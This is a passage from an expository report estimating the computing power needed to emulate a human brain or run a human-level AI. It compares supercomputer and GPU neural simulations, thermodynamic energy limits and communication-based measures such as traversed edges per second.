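A cycle isn't the same as a FLOP, since a processor may do several operations in one cycle or spend hundreds of cycles waiting for memory. Still, the figure is roughly a thousand times lower than the estimate from scaling up the Blue Gene run by number of neurons. Much of the difference comes from the neuron models. Izhikevich's model takes 13 operations per simulated millisecond, and six Hodgkin-Huxley compartments take 7,200.

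A simulation can save memory by regenerating the wiring as it runs if the network is made up and its connections follow a formula. A scanned brain's connections don't follow any known formula, so an emulation would have to store them. It would also have to store each change in a synapse's strength, or it would forget whatever it learned.

### A mouse cortex in detail

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex. They ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs 4.4×10^17 FLOP/s. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and draws on the Allen Institute's data on real cells and connections. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the project, told GeekWire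 that each neuron has hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds on the whole of Fugaku. Arkhipov considered this impressive, because models with so much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

Fugaku took 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity, long enough to perform up to 1.4×10^19 FLOP. Scaling from the nine million neurons in the paper's title to the 10^11 in a human brain gives 1.6×10^23 FLOP/s for a real-time simulation. The corrected theoretical estimate for a detailed electrical model, which assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron, was 10^21 FLOP/s.

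Fugaku can't have used much of its capacity to solve the neurons' equations. It has 7.6 million processor cores, so each core simulated only one or two neurons. If a neuron has 300 compartments and each takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, all nine million neurons would need about 3×10^15 FLOP per simulated second, or 0.02% of what was available. Real ion channels are more varied than those in the classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, but even ten times as much arithmetic would use only 0.2%.

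The equations may have needed less than that. The website of Neulite, the simulation program, lists the neurons as "perisomatic" models, which have voltage-sensitive channels at the cell body and treat the dendrites as passive. So although the simulation divides each dendrite into many pieces, it leaves out the local dendritic spikes that are a large part of the dispute over how much a neuron computes.

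Arkhipov also said the results suggest that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but it might run very slowly. The macaque has about 670 times as many neurons as the mouse model, so if the time per neuron stayed the same, simulating one second of brain activity would take nearly six hours. It could take less, because a core simulating hundreds of neurons would spend less of its time waiting.

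### Simpler neurons in larger networks

Most large simulations use point neurons, which have a single voltage and no dendrites. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) tests NEST GPU, a program that spreads such networks over many graphics chips. One test used a model of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex. The model includes one square millimetre of each area at a realistic cell density, for a total of 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. On 32 Nvidia V100 chips, simulating one second of activity took about 15 seconds.

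A V100 performs about 1.5×10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Its higher rate of 10^14 FLOP/s applies only to low-precision matrix multiplication, which is of little use here. The 32 chips could therefore have done 7×10^15 FLOP for each simulated second. The table compares this with the Blue Gene and Fugaku runs.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds per simulated second | FLOP available per simulated second | Scaled to 10^11 neurons | Scaled to 10^15 synapses |
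|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex model, Blue Gene (6 compartments) | 2.2×10^7 | 1.1×10^10 | 5,942 | 7×10^16 | 3×10^20 | 6×10^21 |
| Macaque visual areas, 32 V100s (point neurons) | 4.1×10^6 | 2.4×10^10 | 15 | 7×10^15 | 2×10^20 | 3×10^20 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (hundreds of compartments) | 9×10^6 | 2.6×10^10 | 32 | 1.4×10^19 | 1.6×10^23 | 5×10^23 |

Scaled up to a human brain, the macaque run comes to about 10,000 times the 2×10^16 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom's formula gives for a brain of simple spiking neurons. For the macaque model itself, the formula gives between 7×10^11 and 3×10^12 FLOP per simulated second, at most 0.04% of what the chips could have done. This assumes 10 operations per neuron every tenth of a millisecond, 10 per synaptic event, and 1 to 10 spikes per neuron each second.

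These runs show that the formula is a poor guide to the size of machine someone would need today. They don't show that it is wrong, because it counts the operations that a model's equations require. They also don't show that matching a brain's abilities takes 10^20 or 10^23 FLOP/s, since better software could run the same models on less hardware and a simpler model might match those abilities.

### Networks of human size

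Several groups have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, or a large part of one. In 2020 Hiroshi Yamaura, Jun Igarashi and Tadashi Yamazaki ran a model of a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, on Japan's K computer. It ran 578 times slower than real time. The K computer could perform about 10^16 FLOP/s, or 6×10^18 FLOP in the time it took to simulate one second. That is a twentieth of the figure obtained by scaling the macaque run to that many neurons, probably because the cerebellum has many granule cells, which have few synapses.

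The same program later simulated 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses on Fugaku, in a model of the cortex, cerebellum and thalamus. RIKEN, the research institute that houses Fugaku, calls this the world's first human-scale simulation. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues described a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on about 14,000 graphics chips.

Both networks have close to as many neurons as a human brain but fewer synapses, averaging about 780 and 560 per neuron, compared with the textbook range of 1,000 to 10,000. Golosio and colleagues add that Lu's program doesn't store information about individual synapses.

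NEST GPU does store each synapse, so its networks have fewer neurons. *Scalable Construction* describes a run on 1,024 chips of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, with 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. *Towards brain scale simulations using NEST GPU* (2025) reports a run on the whole machine, with 12,000 chips, 3.4 billion neurons and 38 trillion synapses, which it describes as about a quarter of the human cortex. Golosio and colleagues describe a slightly smaller network, with 35 trillion synapses, as only about a tenth of the cortex's connections. These fractions must be based on very different totals for the cortex, roughly 1.5×10^14 and 3.5×10^14 synapses.

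Golosio and colleagues calculate from the program's memory use that JUPITER, a German supercomputer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses. That would match the size of the human cortex, by lower estimates of its synapse count. They did not run the network.

### What the 2025 report estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for two simple kinds of emulation. The less demanding one uses integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect on the next neuron rises and fades. The other uses neurons with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments and synapses that also weaken or strengthen briefly when spikes arrive in quick succession. Both leave out long-term changes in synapses, so neither can form new memories. They also leave out glia and the chemicals that act on many cells at once.

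Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain would take about 10^14 FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At the same memory per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (thousands of terabytes), and more if human neurons have more synapses than mouse neurons. A fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, would need 2 to 4 gigabytes and less than 10^12 FLOP/s. They say a single modern graphics chip is enough to simulate an insect's whole nervous system.

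They expect that simulating a human brain with a program that works in fixed time steps would take a cluster on the scale of Colossus, an AI data centre that had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips when they wrote. Those chips provide about 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Such simulations typically update everything every 0.1 milliseconds, so 10^15 synapses would take 10^19 FLOP/s even if each update needed only one operation.

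Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the total by a few orders of magnitude, even if the five-compartment neurons still had to be updated at every step. All these figures cover only solving the equations, and exclude the computation needed to fit a model to recordings before it runs. They warn that the actual speed also depends on the software, memory and connections between chips.

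### Why the machines run so far below their peak speed

The first reason is the way a simulation uses memory. A neuron in the macaque model has about 5,900 synapses. When the neuron fires, the program reads each target's address and synaptic weight from memory, then adds the weight to the target's input. If the address and weight together take eight bytes, the chip does one addition for every eight bytes it reads. A V100 can read about 9×10^11 bytes a second, enough for 1.1×10^11 additions, which is less than 1% of its peak speed.

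In practice it does worse than that, because the targets are scattered through memory. Chips fetch data in blocks, so a program that needs one four-byte number may have to fetch 32 bytes. The benchmark behind a supercomputer's headline speed uses each number many times after fetching it, whereas a brain simulation uses a synaptic weight once and may not need it again for a second or more. Some researchers therefore rate computers for this work by traversed edges per second, the number of connections a computer can follow each second, instead of by FLOP/s.

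Storing the connections is a second problem. At eight bytes each, the macaque model's 24.2 billion synapses take up about 190 gigabytes, far more than one V100 can hold. Golosio and colleagues used a separate chip for each of the 32 areas because each chip had limited memory, not because the computation required 32 chips. On Leonardo, where each chip has 64 gigabytes of memory, they put only 225,000 neurons and 2.5 billion synapses on each.

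James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex avoided this by using Izhikevich's trick. Their program generated the macaque model's connections and weights whenever a neuron fired, instead of storing them, so the whole model ran on a single high-end graphics card, according to NVIDIA. This uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, but it has the same drawbacks as it did in 2005.

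When a model is spread over many chips, its spikes have to travel between them. Golosio and colleagues call this the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. In their program, each chip keeps a stand-in for every outside neuron that connects to one of its own, along with tables for directing incoming spikes to the right place. In large simulations, these tables take up a lot of memory. Moving some of them to the slower memory of the computer's main processor leaves room for a larger network but slows the simulation.

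The wiring determines how much traffic passes between chips. In the network simulated on Leonardo, every neuron receives 11,250 connections from neurons chosen at random. With 1,024 chips, a typical neuron has about 11 targets on each chip, so almost every spike has to reach every chip. In the cortex, by contrast, many connections reach only a few hundred micrometres, and a limited share of neurons send signals to distant areas. Putting neighbouring neurons on the same chip could avoid many messages, but NEST GPU users still have to arrange this by hand.

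Each chip also has to wait for the others' spikes from one stretch of simulated time before it can start the next, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole simulation. If the chips exchange spikes every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, a real-time simulation has only a tenth of a millisecond for each round of calculations and messages. Adding chips shortens the calculations, but messages still take time to cross the machine. This probably explains much of Fugaku's low efficiency on the mouse cortex, since each core had only one or two neurons and there was little calculation left to divide.

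Faster processors alone won't fix any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures showing that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Memory capacity has fallen behind too. In their comparison, El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, is about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

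Better software could recover some of the lost speed. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that AI companies have spent a decade learning to spread their programs efficiently over many chips, while neuroscientists have only recently begun to use such chips on a large scale. Golosio and colleagues cut the time to set up the macaque model from 686 seconds to 56 by building its connections directly on the graphics chips, but the simulation itself hardly got faster.

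### Neuromorphic chips

Some engineers have designed chips for networks of spiking neurons. These neuromorphic chips have many small processing units, each with its own memory beside it, so the synaptic weights don't have to travel far. A unit does most of its work only when a spike arrives, so silent synapses take almost no computing. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses on one chip. Hala Point, a system Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

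The design doesn't reduce the number of synapses the machine has to store. Storing 10^14 would take nearly 800 Hala Points, and 10^15 would take nearly 8,000. Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, so a model with realistic wiring would reach the machine's synapse limit long before its neuron limit. Spikes still have to travel between chips.

Some models also don't suit this hardware. The voltage in a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron changes continuously, so the chip has to keep calculating between spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues add that in a large, densely connected network with many spikes, tracking them can use up the computing saved on silent synapses. The brain's low average firing rates make this less likely. Ordinary chips can also achieve part of the saving, and some programs for graphics chips already skip silent synapses.

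### Size, speed and behaviour

A simulation can be very large and still have little in common with a brain. The network on Leonardo has 38 trillion synapses, but it consists of two randomly connected populations of neurons, one that excites other neurons and one that inhibits them. Its builders wanted to test how the program performs at different sizes, and random connections are good enough for that.

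The mouse cortex model is much closer to biology, but Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be inaccurate or incomplete. His model has no plasticity, so its connections never change. It also leaves out the chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond, and includes only a rough version of the signals from the senses. He said making such models realistic would require much more experimental data.

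Data are even scarcer for humans. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to see the synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Anyone building a human-scale model therefore has to fill in nearly all the connections using statistical rules. RIKEN reports that its model of 45 billion neurons reproduced the beta and gamma waves of a brain at rest. This is some evidence that the model's balance of excitation and inhibition is realistic, but much simpler networks also produce such rhythms, so they are little evidence that the model could see, remember or decide anything.

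Better tests exist for smaller animals. In the ZAPBench benchmark, a model receives ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and has to predict the next thirty seconds. Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed putting a simulated animal in an unfamiliar environment to see whether it behaves as a real one would. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten aspects of realism, and none scored highly on all ten.

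Some of the best results so far come from very small models. Researchers have built models of the adult fruit fly's brain from its connectome, a map of all the connections in the brain. These models correctly predicted how neurons respond and what certain circuits do when a fly feeds or grooms itself. The largest human-scale simulation has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's brain.

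## Limits set by energy and communication

Every estimate so far depends on a guess about which parts of the brain's biology a computer would have to reproduce. Two other methods are meant to avoid that guess. One is to calculate how much computing the laws of physics would allow with the amount of energy the brain uses. The other starts from how fast the brain moves information from place to place.

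Some physical limits are far too high to be useful. In 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5×10^50 operations a second, and that its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Carlsmith uses a much tighter limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961.

### The least heat from erasing a bit

Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and a computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states before the reset and has one afterwards. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so the reset lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, that means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat into them. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin,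 this comes to:

1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3×10^-21 joules per bit

Most estimates of the brain's energy use are between 10 and 20 watts, or joules per second. At the high end, the brain can erase at most:

20 ÷ (3×10^-21) = 7×10^21 bits a second

Perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes into upkeep rather than signalling, but excluding that share would lower the energy-based ceiling on its computation by less than half. Cold air around the head doesn't raise the ceiling much, because the brain has to pass its heat to the blood and skull, which are warm.

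David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that Landauer's original formula applies to a simple case. According to Carlsmith, Wolpert thinks a rigorous calculation for the brain would take a large research project, and he expects the original formula to greatly overstate how much the brain computes.

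### From erasures to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and returns one of the same length. Unless the computer keeps one of the inputs, an 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits, so 20 watts allows at most 9×10^20 such operations a second. The intermediate steps erase more bits. The most efficient digital multiplier design that Carlsmith cites erases 512 bits when multiplying two 8-bit numbers, which reduces the maximum to about 10^19 operations a second.

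These figures limit the brain only if it does something like FLOPs, and it might not. Landauer's argument doesn't limit computing that loses no information. For example, splitting a number into its two prime factors loses no information, because multiplying the factors gives the number back, but finding them can take an enormous number of FLOPs. In theory, a programmer can rewrite any program so that almost every step can be undone, using a little more time and memory, although some researchers still dispute the details. A brain that worked this way could do the equivalent of more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s on 20 watts.

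Carlsmith therefore also has to assume that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it. The physicists Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan both seemed to expect this. Riedel's example is a person dodging a rock. The eyes receive trillions of photons, and the brain has to reduce them to a choice between left and right, discarding nearly all of the information. Paul Christiano was less sure that erasing is the natural way to compute. If evolution had found parts that could do useful work reversibly, brains might have relied on them from the start.

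Carlsmith is more persuaded by how much energy the brain's parts waste. Computing below Landauer's limit would take extremely efficient hardware, which engineers have tried for decades to build with little success. A molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 25 kT. A typical spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion of these molecules, and Carlsmith puts the spike's total energy at 10^10 to 10^11 kT. The brain is also warm and noisy, and it sends many of its signals by diffusion, which always increases entropy. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Since the brain uses at most about 2×10^20 molecules a second, that would limit it to about 2×10^19 FLOP/s.

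Some biological processes come close to the limit. The machinery that assembles proteins uses only about ten times the minimum energy. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, told Carlsmith that some processes in the brain might be nearly reversible too, though he saw no evidence of anything in biology like what engineers in his field are trying to do.

Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s, and that even 10^20 is probably more than enough, though he doesn't claim that physics proves this. His best arguments compare the brain's energy use directly with the work it does, and would be about as strong without Landauer's formula.

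We can still use the ceiling to test some of the higher estimates. Tuszynski estimates that the brain's microtubules change state 10^28 times a second. If each change erased one bit, the brain would need 30 megawatts. The estimate based on a seven-layer network that imitates a single neuron is harder to exclude. Scaled up to the whole brain, the network needs 2×10^21 FLOP/s, which is below the limit on erasures but above the limit on 8-bit operations. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s for a model with metabolites is far above both limits, but this doesn't count against it, because simulating a chemical reaction can take many more operations than the reaction performs. The energy argument applies to matching the brain's abilities, not to emulating its chemistry.

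### Merkle's estimate from nerve signals

Merkle had used the brain's energy in a different way in 1989, in the same article as his estimate from the retina. He asked how much energy a nerve signal takes in practice. Many axons have a fatty sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the signal jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a small stretch of membrane, which the cell then has to recharge. Merkle treated the membrane as a capacitor of 9×10^-13 farads at 0.11 volts:

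½ × 9×10^-13 × 0.11² = 5×10^-15 joules per jump

His textbook gave the brain's total energy use as 25 watts, which he reduced to 10 to exclude energy not used for computing. Ten watts is enough for 2×10^15 jumps a second.

To convert jumps into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. People can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second. In that time, a signal can travel about 100 millimetres and pass through at most 100 synapses in a row, so he assumed one synapse per millimetre, which makes a jump roughly equal to a synaptic operation. His final range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations a second also draws on his estimates from the retina and from counting synapses, so it doesn't show the uncertainty in the energy calculation alone.

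The weak point in Merkle's estimate is the distance between synapses, which he set too high. He followed one path through a chain of neurons, but each spike also spreads along the axon's branches to thousands of other synapses. If a neuron had 1,000 synapses a millimetre apart, its axon would be a metre long. A hundred billion such axons, each 0.3 micrometres thick, would fill about seven litres, nearly five times the volume of the brain. Real synapses must be much closer together, so a signal reaches more of them per millimetre than he assumed.

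He also underestimated the energy. A spike that uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules takes about 2.6×10^-10 joules, the energy of 50,000 of his jumps. At that rate, 10 watts is enough for 4×10^10 spikes a second, or 0.4 for each of 10^11 neurons. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, that makes 4×10^13 to 4×10^14 synaptic events a second. This is within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15, but the agreement isn't independent evidence, because Carlsmith's low firing rates are partly based on the same work by Peter Lennie on the energy of spikes.

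### Is the brain close to the limit?

Some people think the brain computes nearly as efficiently as physics allows. In a discussion on the forecasting site Metaculus, the physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote that he would be surprised if evolution had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. If he is right, the brain might be doing the equivalent of 10^19 FLOP/s or more.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that this expectation has little support. An axon uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike, but this only moves a bit of information from one place to another, without computing anything. He also doubted that the brain does millions of FLOPs of unavoidable work per spike.

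The numbers support Byrnes. At the theoretical minimum, the energy of one cortical spike is enough to erase about 9×10^10 bits or perform about 10^10 8-bit operations. If the brain were within a factor of 100 of that limit, each spike would have to be equivalent to at least 10^8 operations. A spike reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so this would be at least 10^4 to 10^5 operations per synaptic event, whereas Carlsmith's high figure for passing on the signal is 100.

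Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and hardware, reached a similar conclusion to Aguirre's by a different argument. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. In a summary quoted in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Cannell describes a computer as made of simpler computers, down to elements a few nanometres across. He argued that erasing a bit reliably takes about 1 electronvolt, roughly fifty times Landauer's minimum, and that wires inevitably waste energy too. Because synapses use analogue signals, he estimated that the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts.

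*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* responds to these points. A device can recover part of the energy that holds a bit in place, so erasing the bit, even very reliably, needs to dissipate only kT ln 2. Nothing in physics requires analogue signals, and a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in theory take less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

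Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which erase information as they work, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He still doubted that reversible computers would ever be practical, and thought that links using light were too bulky for the short connections on a chip. By then they mostly disagreed about what engineers might one day build. Neither claimed that the brain is as efficient as physics allows.

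Cannell's view also doesn't support the claim that the brain does an enormous amount of computing. If each multiplication takes 6,000 electronvolts, 20 watts is enough for only 2×10^16 a second, even if the wiring uses no energy. If he is right about what conventional hardware needs, the upper limit drops into Carlsmith's main range. The limit stays high if his critic is right, but there is little reason to think the brain comes close to it.

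| Operation | Joules each | Number a second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, at Landauer's limit | 3×10^-21 | 7×10^21 |
| 8-bit FLOP that loses only 8 bits | 2×10^-20 | 9×10^20 |
| Using one ATP molecule | 10^-19 | 2×10^20 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication that erases 512 bits | 1.5×10^-18 | 10^19 |
| 8-bit analogue multiplication, by Cannell's estimate | 10^-15 | 2×10^16 |
| Merkle's one-millimetre jump | 5×10^-15 | 4×10^15 |
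| FLOP on an Nvidia V100 | 3×10^-12 | 7×10^12 |
| Spike in the cortex | 2.6×10^-10 | 8×10^10 |

### Traversed edges per second

In large computers, moving data often takes more effort than calculating, and the same may be true of the brain. AI Impacts guesses that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes into communication, based on figures for the energy used by spikes and resting neurons. Communication is also easier to measure than computation, because spikes seem to carry most of the brain's long-distance messages and researchers can count them without knowing what the brain is calculating.

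AI Impacts uses a measure called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which comes from the Graph 500 benchmark. In the benchmark, a computer builds a large random network of points joined by links, or edges. It then picks 64 starting points and, from each one, follows the links outwards until it has searched the network. The score is the number of links it follows per second.

A brain can't run the benchmark, but AI Impacts treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links, so that a spike arriving at a synapse counts as one traversed edge. It multiplies its range for synapses by its range for firing rates:

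1.8×10^14 × 0.1 = 0.18×10^14 TEPS

3.2×10^14 × 2 = 6.4×10^14 TEPS

In November 2014 the fastest machine on the benchmark, an American supercomputer called Sequoia, reached 0.23×10^14, just inside this range.

The comparison ignores communication inside neurons. It also assumes that a spike carries no more information than a step along a link. A spike's exact timing could carry extra information, but AI Impacts expects little difference, because doubling the number of moments at which a neuron could fire adds only one bit to the message. A point in the benchmark has 32 links on average, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting incoming and outgoing synapses. The benchmark's links are random, though, and a brain with many local connections should be easier for a computer to traverse.

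For a simulation that tracks every neuron's spikes, the TEPS figure is roughly the minimum rate at which the computer must communicate. Converting it to FLOP/s requires a much bigger assumption, that brains have the same ratio of communication to computation as supercomputers. AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers and found that they typically achieved 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOPs per edge. At that ratio, the estimate of 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS becomes 0.9 to 33.7×10^16 FLOP/s.

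This is the usual count of synaptic events multiplied by 530. The 530 comes from how engineers balanced processors and connections in eight machines, whereas Carlsmith based his 1 to 100 FLOPs per event on what a synapse does. AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar balance. Sandberg warns in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that a processor operation, a FLOP and a traversed edge may not correspond to one another at all.

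The ratio also changes over time because processing speed grows faster than bandwidth. If TEPS grows at the same rate as bandwidth, then at the growth rates Zanichelli and colleagues cite, machines built ten years later would do 20 to 45 times as many FLOPs per edge. The same calculation would then produce an estimate of up to 1.5×10^19 FLOP/s for the same brain.

### Comparing the brain with a graphics chip

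Carlsmith also describes a method suggested by Christiano, who compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100. Allowing about 10 bits per spike, Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 can fetch 10^12 bytes a second from its memory and exchange 3×10^11 with other chips, so it is 10 times faster at short range and 300 times faster at long range. If we know only that one computer moves data faster than another, a reasonable first guess is that it also computes at least as fast. The V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so by this reasoning the brain performs no more than that.

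AI Impacts' range starts about a hundred times higher, partly because it counts each spike at every synapse it reaches, which multiplies the total by thousands. If each spike is counted only once, 10^11 neurons firing once a second at 10 bits per spike would send out about 10^11 bytes a second, which is Christiano's short-range figure.

A more careful version of this argument would consider how evolution should have divided the brain's energy and space between communication and computation. If the brain did the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s with so little bandwidth, much of that computing capacity would sit idle waiting for data, and evolution would have favored more connections instead. But the best balance depends on the task and on the resources needed to build each part, which differ greatly between cells and silicon.

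Carlsmith thinks the approach deserves more work, but he hasn't checked the figures and gives them little weight. The comparison also leaves out memory, and the V100 has much less of it than the brain. Each chip holds about 3×10^10 bytes, so storing one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 chips. Together they would perform 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s, thousands of times more than the estimate based on bandwidth.

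## Why a mind that does not copy the brain may need less

An upload has to reproduce everything in a particular brain that affects how that brain behaves. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that can do the range of intellectual work a person can, may use any algorithm that works, so its designers can leave out any brain process they find a way to do without. Sotala drew this contrast in 2012. The brain's methods evolved to suit cells and may run badly on a chip, so an AGI might need much less computing power than an upload.

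Sotala's figures probably exaggerate the difference in computing power between uploads and other minds. For uploads he gave Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. For minds of any kind he listed 10^14 FLOP/s, the 10^11 that he wrongly credited to Moravec, and J. Storrs Hall's view that present-day computers were enough. The low end for uploads is 10,000 times Moravec's real estimate of 10^14. But if the program skips silent synapses, the low end falls to about 2×10^16, which is 200 times Moravec's estimate. Designers who can use any algorithm may also use an inefficient one, so the AGI they build could need more computing power than an upload.

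How much a better algorithm saves depends on the problem. Sotala cites a report by advisers to the US president on a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. OpenAI found a smaller gain for neural networks that recognise images, where the computation needed to train one to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Nobody knows which of these problems is more like running a human-level mind.

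### Copying a machine or doing its job

Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, describes two ways to multiply two numbers on a laptop. The laptop's processor can multiply them directly, which takes a few clock cycles. Or it can simulate the chip of a pocket calculator, tracking thousands of transistors and wires as the simulated chip does the multiplication. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude longer.

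His other example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz (3 million cycles a second). In 2011 a programmer who wanted to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to run his emulator in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times as fast. Less faithful emulators had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. They needed patches for particular games and didn't always reproduce the picture exactly, but the games were still recognizable. Giving up perfect accuracy reduced the necessary clock speed by a factor of about 120. Simulating a machine's individual transistors takes far more computing power. In 2011 even the fastest PC could not run a transistor-level simulation of the 1972 game *Pong* in real time.

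These examples show that copying a machine's parts can take far more computing than its job requires, but that may not be true of the brain. People knew what multiplication was before they built calculators, and the console emulator's programmers could see when a game went wrong and fix it, but nobody has a comparable description of thinking.

Bostrom applied the same idea to the brain. He proposed replacing groups of a thousand neurons with modules, which he expected to reduce computation by a factor of a thousand and memory by at least a factor of ten. He thought that anyone who knew enough to connect a brain's worth of simplified neurons correctly would probably also know enough to design such modules.

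### Byrnes's estimate

Byrnes asked how much computing power it would take to run an AGI that could do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that the methods for building one had been widely known for about three years. In 2023 he gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card could run it at human speed, and an 85% probability that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. He chose gaming PCs because, if one is enough, governments could hardly keep track of every machine able to run an AGI.

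Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second and lowers the top of the range to 10^14. He thinks the brain has about 10^14 synapses. He traces the figure of 10^15 partly to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and partly to a calculation that rounded several numbers up and treated all neurons as if they had as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He also thinks the average neuron fires closer to 0.1 times a second than once.

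Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, and Byrnes uses 1:

10^14 synaptic events a second × 1 FLOP = 10^14 FLOP/s

Byrnes supports this choice with a model of what dendrites do. In a simplified version, a dendrite produces a local spike only if ten neighbouring synapses all receive a spike at the same moment, and any one such cluster is enough. A program can work this out with the logical operations AND and OR instead of multiplying and adding ten numbers for each cluster, so it might use much less than one FLOP per synaptic event. He strongly suspects that real dendrites do other things too.

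He then argues for reducing the estimate further, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. He acknowledges that he doesn't justify the size of this factor, which would bring his estimate to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s. He also expects some smaller savings because an AGI would not need a sense of smell, and evolution has had little time to adapt brains to science. He regards the cerebellum as largely a way of coping with slow nerve signals, a problem that chips don't have.

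Byrnes calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative ceiling because it leaves out all these savings. An RTX 4090 can perform 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s, which is close to that ceiling. But the ceiling is conservative only if one FLOP per event is about right. At Carlsmith's high figure of 100, the same number of events would take 10^16 FLOP/s, and Byrnes would need his full, unjustified hundredfold reduction to get back to 10^14. In reply, a researcher known as Davidad argued for 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, or 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses.

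### How much an adult remembers

A gaming card can't store a number for each of 10^14 synapses. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, while one byte per synapse would take 100,000 gigabytes. Byrnes's conclusion therefore also depends on his claim that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

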